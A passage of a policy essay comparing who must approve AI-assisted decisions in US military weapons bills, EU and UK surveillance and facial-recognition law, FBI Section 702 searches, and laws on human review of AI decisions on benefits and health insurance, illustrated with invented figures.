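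This is hard to reconcile with Sen. Elissa Slotkin's own explanation of the bill. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that militaries must reserve some decisions for humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making". The bill reserves the decision to launch nuclear weapons for humans and allows no waiver, but an autonomous weapon that performs as well as a person could qualify for one.

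### Who would answer for a particular attack

The HALO Act would require the Secretary to ensure that a designated commander is accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to it. This is the most direct attempt in any of the bills to stop officers from blaming the software.

The Act defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with "operational or administrative" authority over the weapon. Read literally, that could be a four-star general, or even an officer who equips the force and has no part in the campaign. No general could weigh every attack in a large campaign, but the general could approve "command posts in this district, this week" as a single class, and the strike on the family's house would go ahead under that standing authorisation. Investigators could still trace the junior officer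 who looked at the file, because the Act requires records of operators' actions. But Congress would have made the general accountable for a decision the general never considered. Schiff could avoid this by designating whoever authorises the particular attack and holding the general accountable for the limits within which that officer works.

The House bill comes closer to this, because the Pentagon would have to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising or terminating a use of force, and that person could be a captain. Its approval rule is weaker than its sponsors suggest. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* reports that Don Beyer said in a press release that no machine should have the power to decide to kill a human being on its own. The bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and because of the "or",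 an operator who only watches an autonomous weapon could satisfy it.

The same bill's check on targets would have done little to protect the family. The analyst already had a satellite image, which may not have come from AI. The image confirmed that a house stood there but could not show who owned the phones. To prevent this kind of mistake, the second source would have to provide evidence about the fact that makes the target lawful.

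Gillibrand's bill best describes what an accountable decision-maker needs. That person must have training in how the application fails, access to the basis for its significant outputs, and the "practical ability" to pause or stop it. These requirements resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. But the Pentagon must provide the information only as far as is "technically feasible", so its duty is weakest for the software that is hardest to explain. The Pentagon may also identify an "accountable chain of decision-makers" instead of one person, even though such a chain failed to stop the invented air strike.

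The bills would go further on training than the directive, whose certification requirement leaves out commanders. Section 1647 calls for rigorous training of commanders and operators, with regular tests of whether operators can identify targets by hand. The HALO Act calls for operators and designated commanders to have training and doctrine "reviewed on a quarterly basis". It's unclear whether they must study the material every three months or only check that it is up to date.

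### Does a more senior approver help?

When a very senior official must sign, everyone knows who is responsible for the approval, and Congress can summon that person to explain it. A defence secretary who must sign each waiver personally, and defend it within days, will probably refuse some requests that a less visible official would have granted. For weapons that can kill without further human input, a slower process may be valuable in itself. Senior officials are also better able to refuse, since few people can overrule them.

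The bills' weakness is that a secretary may sign without knowing the weapon well, having seen only a summary, often written by people who have spent years on it and want it to succeed. Even if Slotkin's bill forbids the Secretary to delegate the signature, no statute can make a secretary read the test data. One remedy would be for the signed document to also name the engineer who examined the data, so that Congress could question both people.

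The other difficulty is the number of reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 weapons fall under the HALO Act's joint review and that engineers make a material change to each of them three times a year. The Act requires one review before development of the changed weapon and another before fielding, so the officials would face 240 reviews a year, about one every working day. At five hours each, an official who took part in every review would spend 1,200 hours on them, more than half of a normal working year. In practice the officials would sign what their staff recommended, or the services would stop describing changes as material.

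Senior officials are not necessarily sceptical either. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, the anthropologist Roberto González asked what Gillibrand's bill would achieve when an under secretary such as Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and strong advocate of military AI, could sign. The objection is fair, although it applies to any rule that relies on one office. The HALO Act requires several officials with different jobs, so it depends less on who holds any one post.

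Senior approval is therefore much better suited to authorising systems than to authorising actions. There are fewer decisions to field a system than to act on its output, and the evidence for them is mostly test results, which stay useful for months, while evidence about a house can go out of date in an afternoon. Most of the bills require senior approval for the system. The exception is the HALO Act, which has a designated commander approve actions, and this is the least convincing part of the bill.

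### Slotkin's error-rate test

Before granting a waiver, the Secretary must certify that the probability of the system "producing a result inconsistent with commander intent" is no higher than the documented error rate of trained human operators who performed "equivalent functions under equivalent conditions". This standard is attractive because it does not demand perfection from a machine when people also make mistakes, and because it would force the Pentagon to measure how often they make them. However, the bill does not specify which people to measure.

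Suppose a drone that selects vehicles to attack makes the wrong choice in 4% of trials. The Pentagon has three sets of records for humans doing the same job:

| Human baseline (invented) | Human error rate | Drone's error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator at night, with 20 seconds per vehicle | 7% | 4% | Passes |
| One rested operator, with two minutes per vehicle | 3% | 4% | Fails |
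| An operator and an analyst who can ask for another look | 1% | 4% | Fails |

All of these people are trained operators. An official who wants the drone will argue that only the first row is equivalent, because the drone also has 20 seconds and the same night-time picture. That natural reading of the words favours the drone. Commanders who had to rely on people would often give them more time or send another aircraft. If the alternative is the slower process in the third row, using the drone instead would quadruple the error rate, yet the drone could still pass the test.

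The word "documented" creates a similar choice. The organisers of an exercise know which vehicles were civilian and can count every mistake, but in war many mistakes never come to light. Human operators might therefore have a documented error rate of 7% in exercises and 1% in combat, even if they performed no better in combat.

The test also adds together different kinds of error. Imagine 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 belong to the enemy and 900 to civilians:

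| Invented trial of 1,000 vehicles | Human operators | Drone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enemy vehicles missed | 30 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked | 9 | 27 |
| All errors | 39 | 32 |
| Error rate | 3.9% | 3.2% |

The drone passes because it misses fewer enemies, even though it attacks three times as many civilian vehicles. A commander intends neither mistake, so the bill counts both equally as results inconsistent with intent.

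An error rate also doesn't show how many attacks are carried out. If human crews carry out 50 attacks a week and 4% are wrong, they make two mistakes. A drone force that carries out 500 a week makes 15, even though only 3% are wrong.

The bill also does not specify how certain the Secretary must be. If the drone makes six errors in 200 trials, its measured error rate is 3%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. If the human error rate is 4%, those trials cannot establish that the drone is better. More testing would narrow the range, but Liang notes that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds.

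The example of the second-hand phones also shows that officials could define the commander's intent after seeing a strike's results. A machine that destroys that house has made no error if the intent was to destroy it, even though a family lived there, but the same strike is a failure if the intent was to kill enemy officers.

Slotkin could repair much of this while keeping the idea. The baseline should be the human process the machine would replace, with its usual time and checks. Attacks on civilians should have a separate limit, and the Secretary should fix the definition of an error before testing starts. Even then, passing the test would show only that the machine performs as well as people in the conditions the testers chose.

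### Too slow, or too weak?

The Pentagon's case against tighter rules is mainly about speed. Hegseth argued in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He has also presented rapid adoption as a matter of national security, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. The memo predates the bills, but the objection applies to them because an enemy may change its drone tactics faster than senior officials can review a file.

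The bills partly address this. Gillibrand's bill allows late notice in extraordinary circumstances, and her bill, Schiff's, the House bill and the Senate committee's text all exempt at least some defences against incoming missiles. The House bill would also require the Secretary to report how far the new rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. That report would be more informative if the Secretary also had to count the mistaken strikes that the rules had stopped.

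Another objection is that the law would add little. MeriTalk reported that General Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said AI helps leaders decide faster but humans remain responsible for decisions on force. In Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI*, Becca Wasser of Bloomberg Economics said Gillibrand's bill in many respects codifies long-standing norms, though she thought it might also check the Pentagon's full embrace of AI. If Cooper is right about current practice, naming the responsible person should add little to commanders' work. A statute would still matter because a new secretary can abandon a norm by issuing a memo.

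Some people who want limits think the bills are too easy to get around. González told Responsible Statecraft that leaving "appropriate" judgement undefined could make Slotkin's bill meaningless, and asked what penalties violators would face. None of the four stand-alone bills sets a penalty for an official who wrongly gives approval. The HALO Act would at least make the Secretary stop using any existing weapon that fails its review. However, another section of the Act calls for the justification for "continued fielding" of weapons that do not comply, which rather undermines the order to stop.

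John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, would rather have Congress vote on dangerous systems than let the executive waive the rules. Gillibrand's joint resolution would give Congress that vote. It could reach the Senate floor within about 50 days of a request, with at most ten hours of debate and no amendments. Members of Congress would know less about the weapon than the Pentagon's reviewers, but they would be independent of the people who built it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association defends both senators' exceptions as very strict, but concedes that a determined Pentagon will find a way around Congress.

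The Senate's defence bill is the most likely of these texts to become law, and it has the largest loophole. Section 1647 makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, subject to human oversight. Operators need the means to intervene only "when appropriate given system design", so a weapon designed to run without contact with an operator might escape the requirement. A closing clause adds that nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-reliant capabilities in a crisis, conflict or war. Pentagon lawyers could read that as permission to field a weapon before anyone has signed for it, just when forces are most likely to use it.

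## Who authorises AI-enabled surveillance and identification?

Surveillance laws often give all or part of the decision to a judge or another outsider who gains nothing if the operation succeeds. This person should find it easier to refuse than a commander approving an air strike, who belongs to the force that wants to carry it out. The European Union requires such outside approval for live facial recognition by police, and Britain requires it for phone taps and hacking. But British police approve their own use of live facial recognition, and the FBI approves its own searches for Americans in a foreign-intelligence database. Whether independent approval protects privacy depends on what the agency tells the approver, and the rules require it to say little about the software.

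### Live face matching in the European Union

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with three narrow exceptions. Each member state may choose which of these, if any, to adopt. The first covers searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second covers imminent threats to life and threats of terrorism. The third covers suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It would cover the man "wanted for robbery" in the invented railway station only if the robbery was armed or organised.

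*Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, an online copy of the Act's text, requires the police to first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of whom the system might harm and how, and register the system in an EU database. They then need permission for each use from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds them. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for this permission to be "express and specific", so a judge should not give general permission to scan a city for a year.

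The judge must find the use necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people sought. According to the text that the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, the judge must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without the system, and the consequences for the rights of "all persons concerned", which at a station means everyone who walks past the camera.

*Prohibited AI Practices* notes that in an emergency the police can start scanning without permission, provided they request it within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. This rule is sensible for a kidnapping, but 24 hours is long enough to cover a football match or demonstration. If 50,000 people pass the camera before a judge reviews the request, deleting their data protects them from later misuse of it but cannot undo a wrongful arrest.

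The Act does not expressly require the police to state the false-alert rate or the match threshold in their request. The impact assessment should discuss the risks to affected groups, using information from the supplier, but Article 5 does not oblige the police to attach it. A judge could therefore weigh the consequences for everyone concerned without knowing how many of them the software will wrongly flag. National laws can fill this gap, since each country that adopts an exception must write its own detailed rules. A good law would require the police to state how many people they expect to scan, how many false alerts they expect at the chosen threshold, and whether those alerts would affect some ethnic groups more than others.

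### Later searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) sets looser rules for searching recordings. Police who use face matching to look for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask permission beforehand or within 48 hours. Permission can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. Unlike Article 5, this provision does not require the administrative authority to be independent.

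The Act also exempts the first identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If a shop's camera records a thief and detectives run the image through a database to get a name, they need no permission. Yet mistaken identifications are most likely to begin at this step. Once the software has produced the wrong name, the police may ask a judge for permission to trace that person through other footage, and the request will look like an ordinary one about a named suspect. For the first identification, the Act instead relies on Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

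Under the Act's original timetable, the rules for recorded footage were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, along with most other duties for high-risk systems.

### Britain's double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, British agencies need a warrant to intercept a person's communications or hack a device. A minister first decides whether the warrant is necessary, for example to protect national security or prevent serious crime, and whether the intrusion is proportionate. For police hacking, a chief constable makes this decision instead. A Judicial Commissioner, who neither answers to voters nor runs the force, must then approve the decision. This arrangement is known as the double lock.

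Commissioners must hold or have held high judicial office, which in England means the High Court or above. The Prime Minister appoints them. In spring 2025, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office announced three reappointments, each for another three years (IPCO, 2025).

The commissioner applies the same principles as a court in judicial review. Courts traditionally ask whether an official's decision was lawful and rational, and do not replace it with their own. On that reading, a commissioner might have to approve a warrant that they would not have issued themselves. But the Act also requires commissioners to take enough care to meet its general privacy duties, which include considering whether less intrusive means would work. Adrian Fulford, the first Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said in guidance in 2018 that asking only whether the minister had been reasonable would not be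 an adequate safeguard. In practice, then, commissioners assess proportionality for themselves, though the statute would allow a successor to apply a less demanding review.

A commissioner who refuses to approve a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask for reconsideration by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office and whose decision is final. An urgent warrant can take effect immediately, but a commissioner must rule on it within three working days. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), 264 of 3,058 interception authorisations that year were urgent, as were 565 of 3,028 hacking authorisations. Nearly one in five hacking authorisations could therefore take effect before a commissioner had reviewed them.

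The Act doesn't require an application to disclose the error rate of any software behind it. If a model picks out a phone because its movements resemble a courier's, and the application states that the phone is "assessed to belong to a courier", a commissioner might reasonably assume that an experienced analyst made that assessment. In 2024 IPCO defined which AI tools fall within its remit, and included those that help agencies prepare applications. Inspectors use that definition after the event, so it may not help a commissioner who is deciding on an application. Commissioners can consult a Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts, which is more technical help than most approvers have, but they need to know that a model was involved before they can think of asking.

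### A police superintendent's decision

The double lock does not cover police who openly scan faces in the street. Under guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, a force that wants to use the cameras should get authorisation from one of its own officers, usually a superintendent or someone more senior.

The officer who authorises live facial recognition must weigh the rights of the people scanned against the likely benefits and look for ways to reduce the intrusion. The College of Policing's *Live facial recognition technology guidance published* adds that each deployment needs supporting intelligence and a fixed start and end. Staff should review the watchlist images before every deployment, and police should use the technology only where less intrusive methods would not achieve the same results.

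A superintendent may know more about the software than a European judge would. The College's guidance defines the false-alert rate, and British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) has chapters on testing, watchlists and performance. But a single percentage can mislead, partly because the officer's own decisions affect it. The software compares each face with every photograph on the watchlist, so a longer list gives it more chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly matches one pair of faces in 10 million:

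| Watchlist (invented) | Chance of a false alert per passer-by | False alerts among 50,000 passers-by |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 photographs | about 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 10,000 photographs | about 1 in 1,000 | 50 |

An officer who approves the longer list increases the expected number of false alerts tenfold, even though the software is unchanged. If only one wanted person walks past, about 50 of the 51 alerts will be wrong. The form the officer signs should include the expected number of false alerts next to the size of the watchlist.

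Police have good arguments for making the decision themselves. A superintendent knows the area, can change the plan when intelligence changes, and answers to a chief constable if the deployment goes badly. Scanning a face for a fraction of a second is also less intrusive than reading someone's messages for six months. But the same officer may be answerable for arrest numbers, and the public cannot see who was put on the watchlist or left off it. The College of Policing addresses this by separating oversight from operational decisions and giving elected police and crime commissioners a role in oversight. This adds independent oversight of the approver, but nobody outside the force has to agree before a deployment.

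In 2020 the Court of Appeal found fault with this kind of self-regulation when it ruled for Ed Bridges, a Cardiff man whom South Wales Police had scanned with facial recognition software. The court held that the force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also never satisfied itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The supplier would not disclose its training data, so an authorising officer who asked about bias could not have found out.

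The campaign group Privacy International (2021) objected that the College's draft guidance bypassed Parliament, and wanted primary legislation to settle whether and how police use the technology. In December 2025, the Home Office opened a consultation on a new legal framework.

### How the FBI approves searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. This includes any messages those foreigners exchange with Americans. FBI staff can search the bureau's share of the data for a particular American, for example by entering an email address. The FBI calls this a query.

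The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, an independent court whose judges come from the ordinary federal courts, reviews the agencies' written procedures once a year but does not review the people they target. The judges grant a standing authorisation, and officials make the individual decisions under it. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

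A 2024 law tightened the FBI's internal rules for searches about Americans. Staff with access to the raw data must pass training every year. Before each search, they must write down their specific factual basis for believing it is likely to find foreign intelligence, and get approval from a supervisor or an FBI attorney. The Justice Department audits every such search within 180 days.

Staff can also run many searches as one "batch job" if the same justification covers all of them. An attorney must approve every batch, whatever its size. ODNI counted 3,486 approved batch queries in the year to November 2025. The safeguard matters because one weak justification can expose many people. According to *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* in the opinion newsletter Locke Step, a surveillance court opinion unsealed in 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper searches, including some on 19,000 donors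 to one congressional campaign.

A name search can be done without AI, although software may have suggested the name. The approval rules that ODNI lists do not require the supervisor to learn how often such suggestions are wrong. A framework issued under President Biden required minimum risk management for high-impact AI in national security. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum replaced the policy behind that framework and supplied no equivalent. EPIC is an advocacy group that opposes the change.

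Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection continues because the law preserves existing court orders, and the rules that govern them, until the orders expire. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) gives the expiry date as 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target.

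The House had passed a renewal of Section 702 in April by 235 votes to 191. According to *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, in the newsletter Banner and Backbone, the bill would have required FBI attorneys rather than supervisors to approve searches for Americans, with a monthly outside review of each search. The Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that in November supporters of renewal hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. Opponents wanted to wait for the new Congress and to require a warrant.

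An attorney is better placed than a supervisor to notice that a justification fails the legal standard, and is probably less invested in the case. But the attorney still works for the FBI, and only a warrant would bring in an outsider before the search. WSOC-TV's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* reports that officials have called a warrant legally unnecessary and too cumbersome. They argue that the government has already collected the messages lawfully. The burden would be smaller than it once was, because the FBI used 7,413 search terms about Americans in the latest year, down from 57,094 two years earlier. Congress could also exempt the searches meant to protect the person concerned, for which ODNI counted 786 terms.

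### Independent, but hearing one side

An outside judge can refuse a request without harming their own career or their unit's results, which is an advantage over the superintendent and the FBI supervisor. But the judge has limited knowledge of the case, because in all these systems the agency writes the file and the person under surveillance, who isn't told about it, cannot correct it.

The FBI applied to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, under a part of the surveillance law that already requires a judge to find probable cause. Judges approved four applications in a row, with no way to see facts that the FBI had left out. An inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email.

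Locke Step defends warrants against people who conclude from this case that they are worthless. It argues that investigators could count the errors only because officials had sworn to a written application. This holds for AI too. If an application has to state that a model ranked the target and how often the model is wrong, someone can later check whether those statements were true. Requiring officials to write this down for an outsider is therefore useful even if the outsider misses a mistake.

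IPCO's independence also depends on its funding. The Home Secretary sets its budget and also decides on many of the warrants its commissioners review. The budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. IPCO has reduced the number of commissioners and the days they work, while the number of warrant applications has stayed roughly level. There is no sign that ministers cut the budget to get easier approvals, but the arrangement is awkward, and a separate vote in Parliament on IPCO's funding would remove that suspicion.

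### How often do approvers refuse?

Judicial Commissioners refused 13 applications in 2024. Dividing IPCO's counts of refusals by its counts of applications gives these rates:

| Type of application, 2024 | Considered | Refused | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Interception of a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 | 0.03% |
| Hacking of a target's equipment | 3,036 | 8 | 0.26% |
| Class warrants for bulk personal datasets | 90 | 1 | 1.1% |
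| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 | 2.1% |
| All other types that a commissioner can refuse | 886 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 | 0.18% |

The American surveillance court also rarely refuses applications. ODNI counted 278 orders issued in 2025 on applications that require probable cause. It described one denial, in which the FBI had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor. The court issued three orders on Section 702 procedures, including one denial. In February 2025, it found that proposed rules for drug-trafficking intelligence did not spell out the stricter standard for information about Americans. The government amended the rules, and the court approved the new version seven weeks later.

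The published figures on FBI searches cover queries that staff ran or that approvers allowed. ODNI's categories do not include requests that a supervisor or attorney refused, so outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate for these approvers, who are the least independent.

A refusal rate of 0.18% looks like a rubber stamp, but the rate combines two unknown quantities. If commissioners never refuse a sound application, then:

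refusal rate = share of applications that are unsound × share of unsound applications that commissioners catch

The published refusal rate doesn't show what share of unsound applications the commissioners caught. They refused 13 of 7,215 applications. If 20 were unsound, they caught 65% of them, which would be respectable, but if 720 were unsound, they caught under 2%.

Commissioners probably receive few unsound applications, because agencies employ lawyers who know what commissioners reject, and a commissioner sees only warrants that a minister or chief constable has already approved. Even before the double lock existed, ministers and senior officials asked for more information 64 times in one year, and ministers refused six interception warrants (Interception of Communications Commissioner, 2016).

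Approvers can also send an application back without refusing it. IPCO recorded 93 cases in 2024 in which commissioners sought clarification from outside the office, about seven times the number of refusals. In most of these cases, the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application. The American court works in a similar way, so its few refusals understate how closely it examines applications. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told senators in 2013 that the court's questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of matters over three months.

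Between 2018 and 2024, commissioners rejected 19 of 872 requests (2.2%) to keep legally privileged material, a far higher rate than for interception. In these cases the commissioner decides whether the public interest in keeping the material outweighs confidentiality, instead of reviewing a minister's conclusion. This may make refusal easier, though the requests could also be weaker. The rejections suggest at least that commissioners do not approve everything by habit.

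### Evidence that would expose a rubber stamp

IPCO could most directly test whether commissioners notice faults by taking old applications, changing one decisive fact in each, and mixing them with live cases. For AI, the altered fact might be a false-alert rate ten times higher than usual, or a score from software that nobody has tested on the relevant population. If commissioners caught 40 of 50 altered files, the low refusal rate would mostly reflect careful applications, but not if they caught only five. The test would take up scarce judicial time, though fifty files a year seems a small burden given that commissioners consider more than 7,000. Staff would also need to make sure that no altered file produced a real warrant.

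A cheaper check is to have a second commissioner decide a random sample of cases without knowing the first decision. Frequent disagreement would show that the outcome depends on who reads the file. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the decisions are sound, because both commissioners could miss the same omission. Publishing reasons also helps, because readers can see why an application was approved. IPCO did this when it summarised five applications by police and other public bodies for communications data connected with journalists. Commissioners approved all five, including one to trace an anonymous caller who had told a reporter where to find an explosive device.

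Applicants predict that surveillance will find something, so an overseer can also compare that prediction with the results. The Record, a news site, reported that 28% of FBI searches for Americans returned any Section 702 data in 2025, down from 38% in 2024. That seems low for searches that staff must believe are likely to find foreign intelligence. But the FBI receives data on only about 3% of Section 702 targets, and ODNI argues that an empty result can clear an innocent person. The figure would be more useful if the FBI published it separately for each kind of justification, and for names that software suggested.

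Approvals of live facial recognition are the easiest to check, because the police learn within minutes whether most alerts were right. A force could publish the number of false alerts the superintendent expected when signing and the number that occurred. If a superintendent repeatedly approves deployments expecting five false alerts and officers get fifty, the force can see that the superintendent underestimates false alerts, which it could not learn from how often the superintendent refuses requests.

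## Who may sign AI-assisted decisions on care and benefits?

Surveillance laws often call for an approver who is independent of the agency. Rules on medical care and public benefits focus more on competence, so that the person who signs knows enough to disagree with the software's output. Some of these rules reserve the decision for members of a profession, usually medicine, and others require training in the AI system. Few require both, although each kind of knowledge helps the signer catch different mistakes.

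Suppose a woman is in a rehabilitation clinic after breaking her hip. Software recommends that her insurer stop paying after 16 days, because similar patients usually go home by then. She lives alone on the third floor of a building without a lift. A doctor who reads her file will notice the stairs, but will probably not know that the software does not use therapy notes sent by fax and so overestimates how well patients from her clinic are walking.

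### The European duty to appoint a competent overseer

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits or healthcare. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely.

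Most of this list would help give overseers causal power and epistemic access. The item on automation bias is weaker, since people can know about the bias and still give in to it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that in a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the necessary support. The Act does not define competence or require any qualification. A benefits office might appoint an experienced caseworker who has taken a half-day course on the software, or a data scientist who has never handled a claim. The wording suggests that neither would be enough if the job requires knowledge of both claims and software, but the deployer makes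 that judgement first.

Bauer, a compliance consultant, argues that regulators can see that an office appointed someone and provided a course, but cannot readily see whether that person would catch a bad refusal. Bauer also describes draft Commission guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Under these, a company cannot escape the high-risk rules by adding a person who cannot in practice overturn the output. That reading is sensible, but regulators would still struggle to find out what the person can do.

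None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A high-risk system already in use on that date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A welfare agency could therefore have a further two years and eight months before it had to apply the new standard for overseers to an existing system, and a private company might never have to apply it to a system whose design did not change significantly.

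The regulation also softened a general duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI were sufficiently "AI literate", but now they only have to take measures to support that literacy. The specific training duty in Article 26 will therefore matter more once it takes effect.

### When a person's involvement counts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such decisions only if a law authorises them, they are necessary for a contract with the person, or the person explicitly consents. These restrictions do not apply if a human takes part, so organisations have an incentive to add a clerk who approves the system's decisions without reviewing them.

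Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher at the Université Grenoble Alpes, suggested that organisations preparing for the AI Act could take cues from this test.

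The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract. This can still be true when a bank employee signs the refusal. By the same reasoning, a prediction of 16 days' rehabilitation could count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it.

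Britain wrote a version of the test into the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling (using personal data to predict things about someone). The Act does not mention the reviewer's competence or authority. Ministers may make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

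The same Act made it easier to make decisions without a human reviewer. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data, including health records. Broadly, an agency could automate a refusal based only on income records more easily than one based on a medical file. When a decision is automated, a competent person reviews it only afterwards and only if the person affected complains, so someone too ill or confused to complain may never get a review.

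### California reserves the refusal for a clinician

American health insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, a process called prior authorisation. Insurers check whether the treatment is medically necessary, and many use software to help. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) forbids the software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues", may make those decisions. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and the patient's individual circumstances. For a patient with a broken hip, those circumstances could include stairs at home, if the clinic mentioned them.

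In decisions on care and benefits, the harm usually comes from a refusal, so the law requires an expert to sign refusals. Other staff may approve a request. A clinician who refuses one must give clinical reasons, and the letter to the treating doctor must include the clinician's name and direct telephone number. The Pentagon's counter-drone officials must also explain their refusals, which puts pressure on them to approve requests, but in California that pressure favours the patient.

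The law is unclear on two points. A lawyer could argue that the competence requirement applies only to "other" professionals, which would let any physician, even a dermatologist, refuse hip rehabilitation. The legislature probably meant it to cover physicians too. The law also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. Read literally, this would stop ordinary staff or software from approving care as medically necessary, although an earlier part of the law implies that staff can.

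SB 1120 requires much less knowledge of the software. Insurers must periodically review its performance and open it to inspection, but they don't have to tell the clinician what the reviews found. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) lists what the law prohibits and requires, and training reviewers in the software's faults is not on the list. A doctor might therefore sign a decision without knowing about the missing faxes, even if the insurer knows.

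### How other states word the rule

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in health insurance decisions in 2025. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more states for 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. The laws share the principle that software should not make the final decision to refuse coverage, but they set different requirements for the person who does. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four of the laws, and the table adds Arizona's.

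| Law | In force from | Who must decide or take part | How far the reviewer may rely on software | What the insurer must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director licensed in Arizona | Not solely; must use independent medical judgement | Written reasons for the refusal |
| Washington SB 5395 | June 2026 | A licensed physician or health professional | Not solely | The overseeing clinician's credentials and specialties, to patient and doctor |
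| Iowa HF 2635 | July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Not solely | The reviewer's qualifications, to the doctor only |
| Georgia SB 444 | January 2027 | A human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | Software may not supersede the peer's judgement | No explicit duty to patients or doctors |
| Utah SB 319 | January 2027 | An individual using medical judgement | Not solely; must use independent medical judgement | Use of AI, to the state and on the insurer's website |

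A clinical peer is usually a clinician with training similar to that of the doctor who requested the treatment. Requiring a peer suits the task better than requiring only a general medical licence. A psychiatrist and an orthopaedic surgeon are both physicians, but only the surgeon regularly sees patients relearning to walk.

Independent judgement requires reviewers to reach their own conclusion. Nebraska's law requires less. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reports that the law bars AI output from being the sole basis for a refusal, so a reviewer who glances at the diagnosis and agrees with the software could claim to have used two sources. A bill in Oklahoma would require even less. According to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026), its human reviewer would not have to exercise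 independent judgement and could rely on the software's output.

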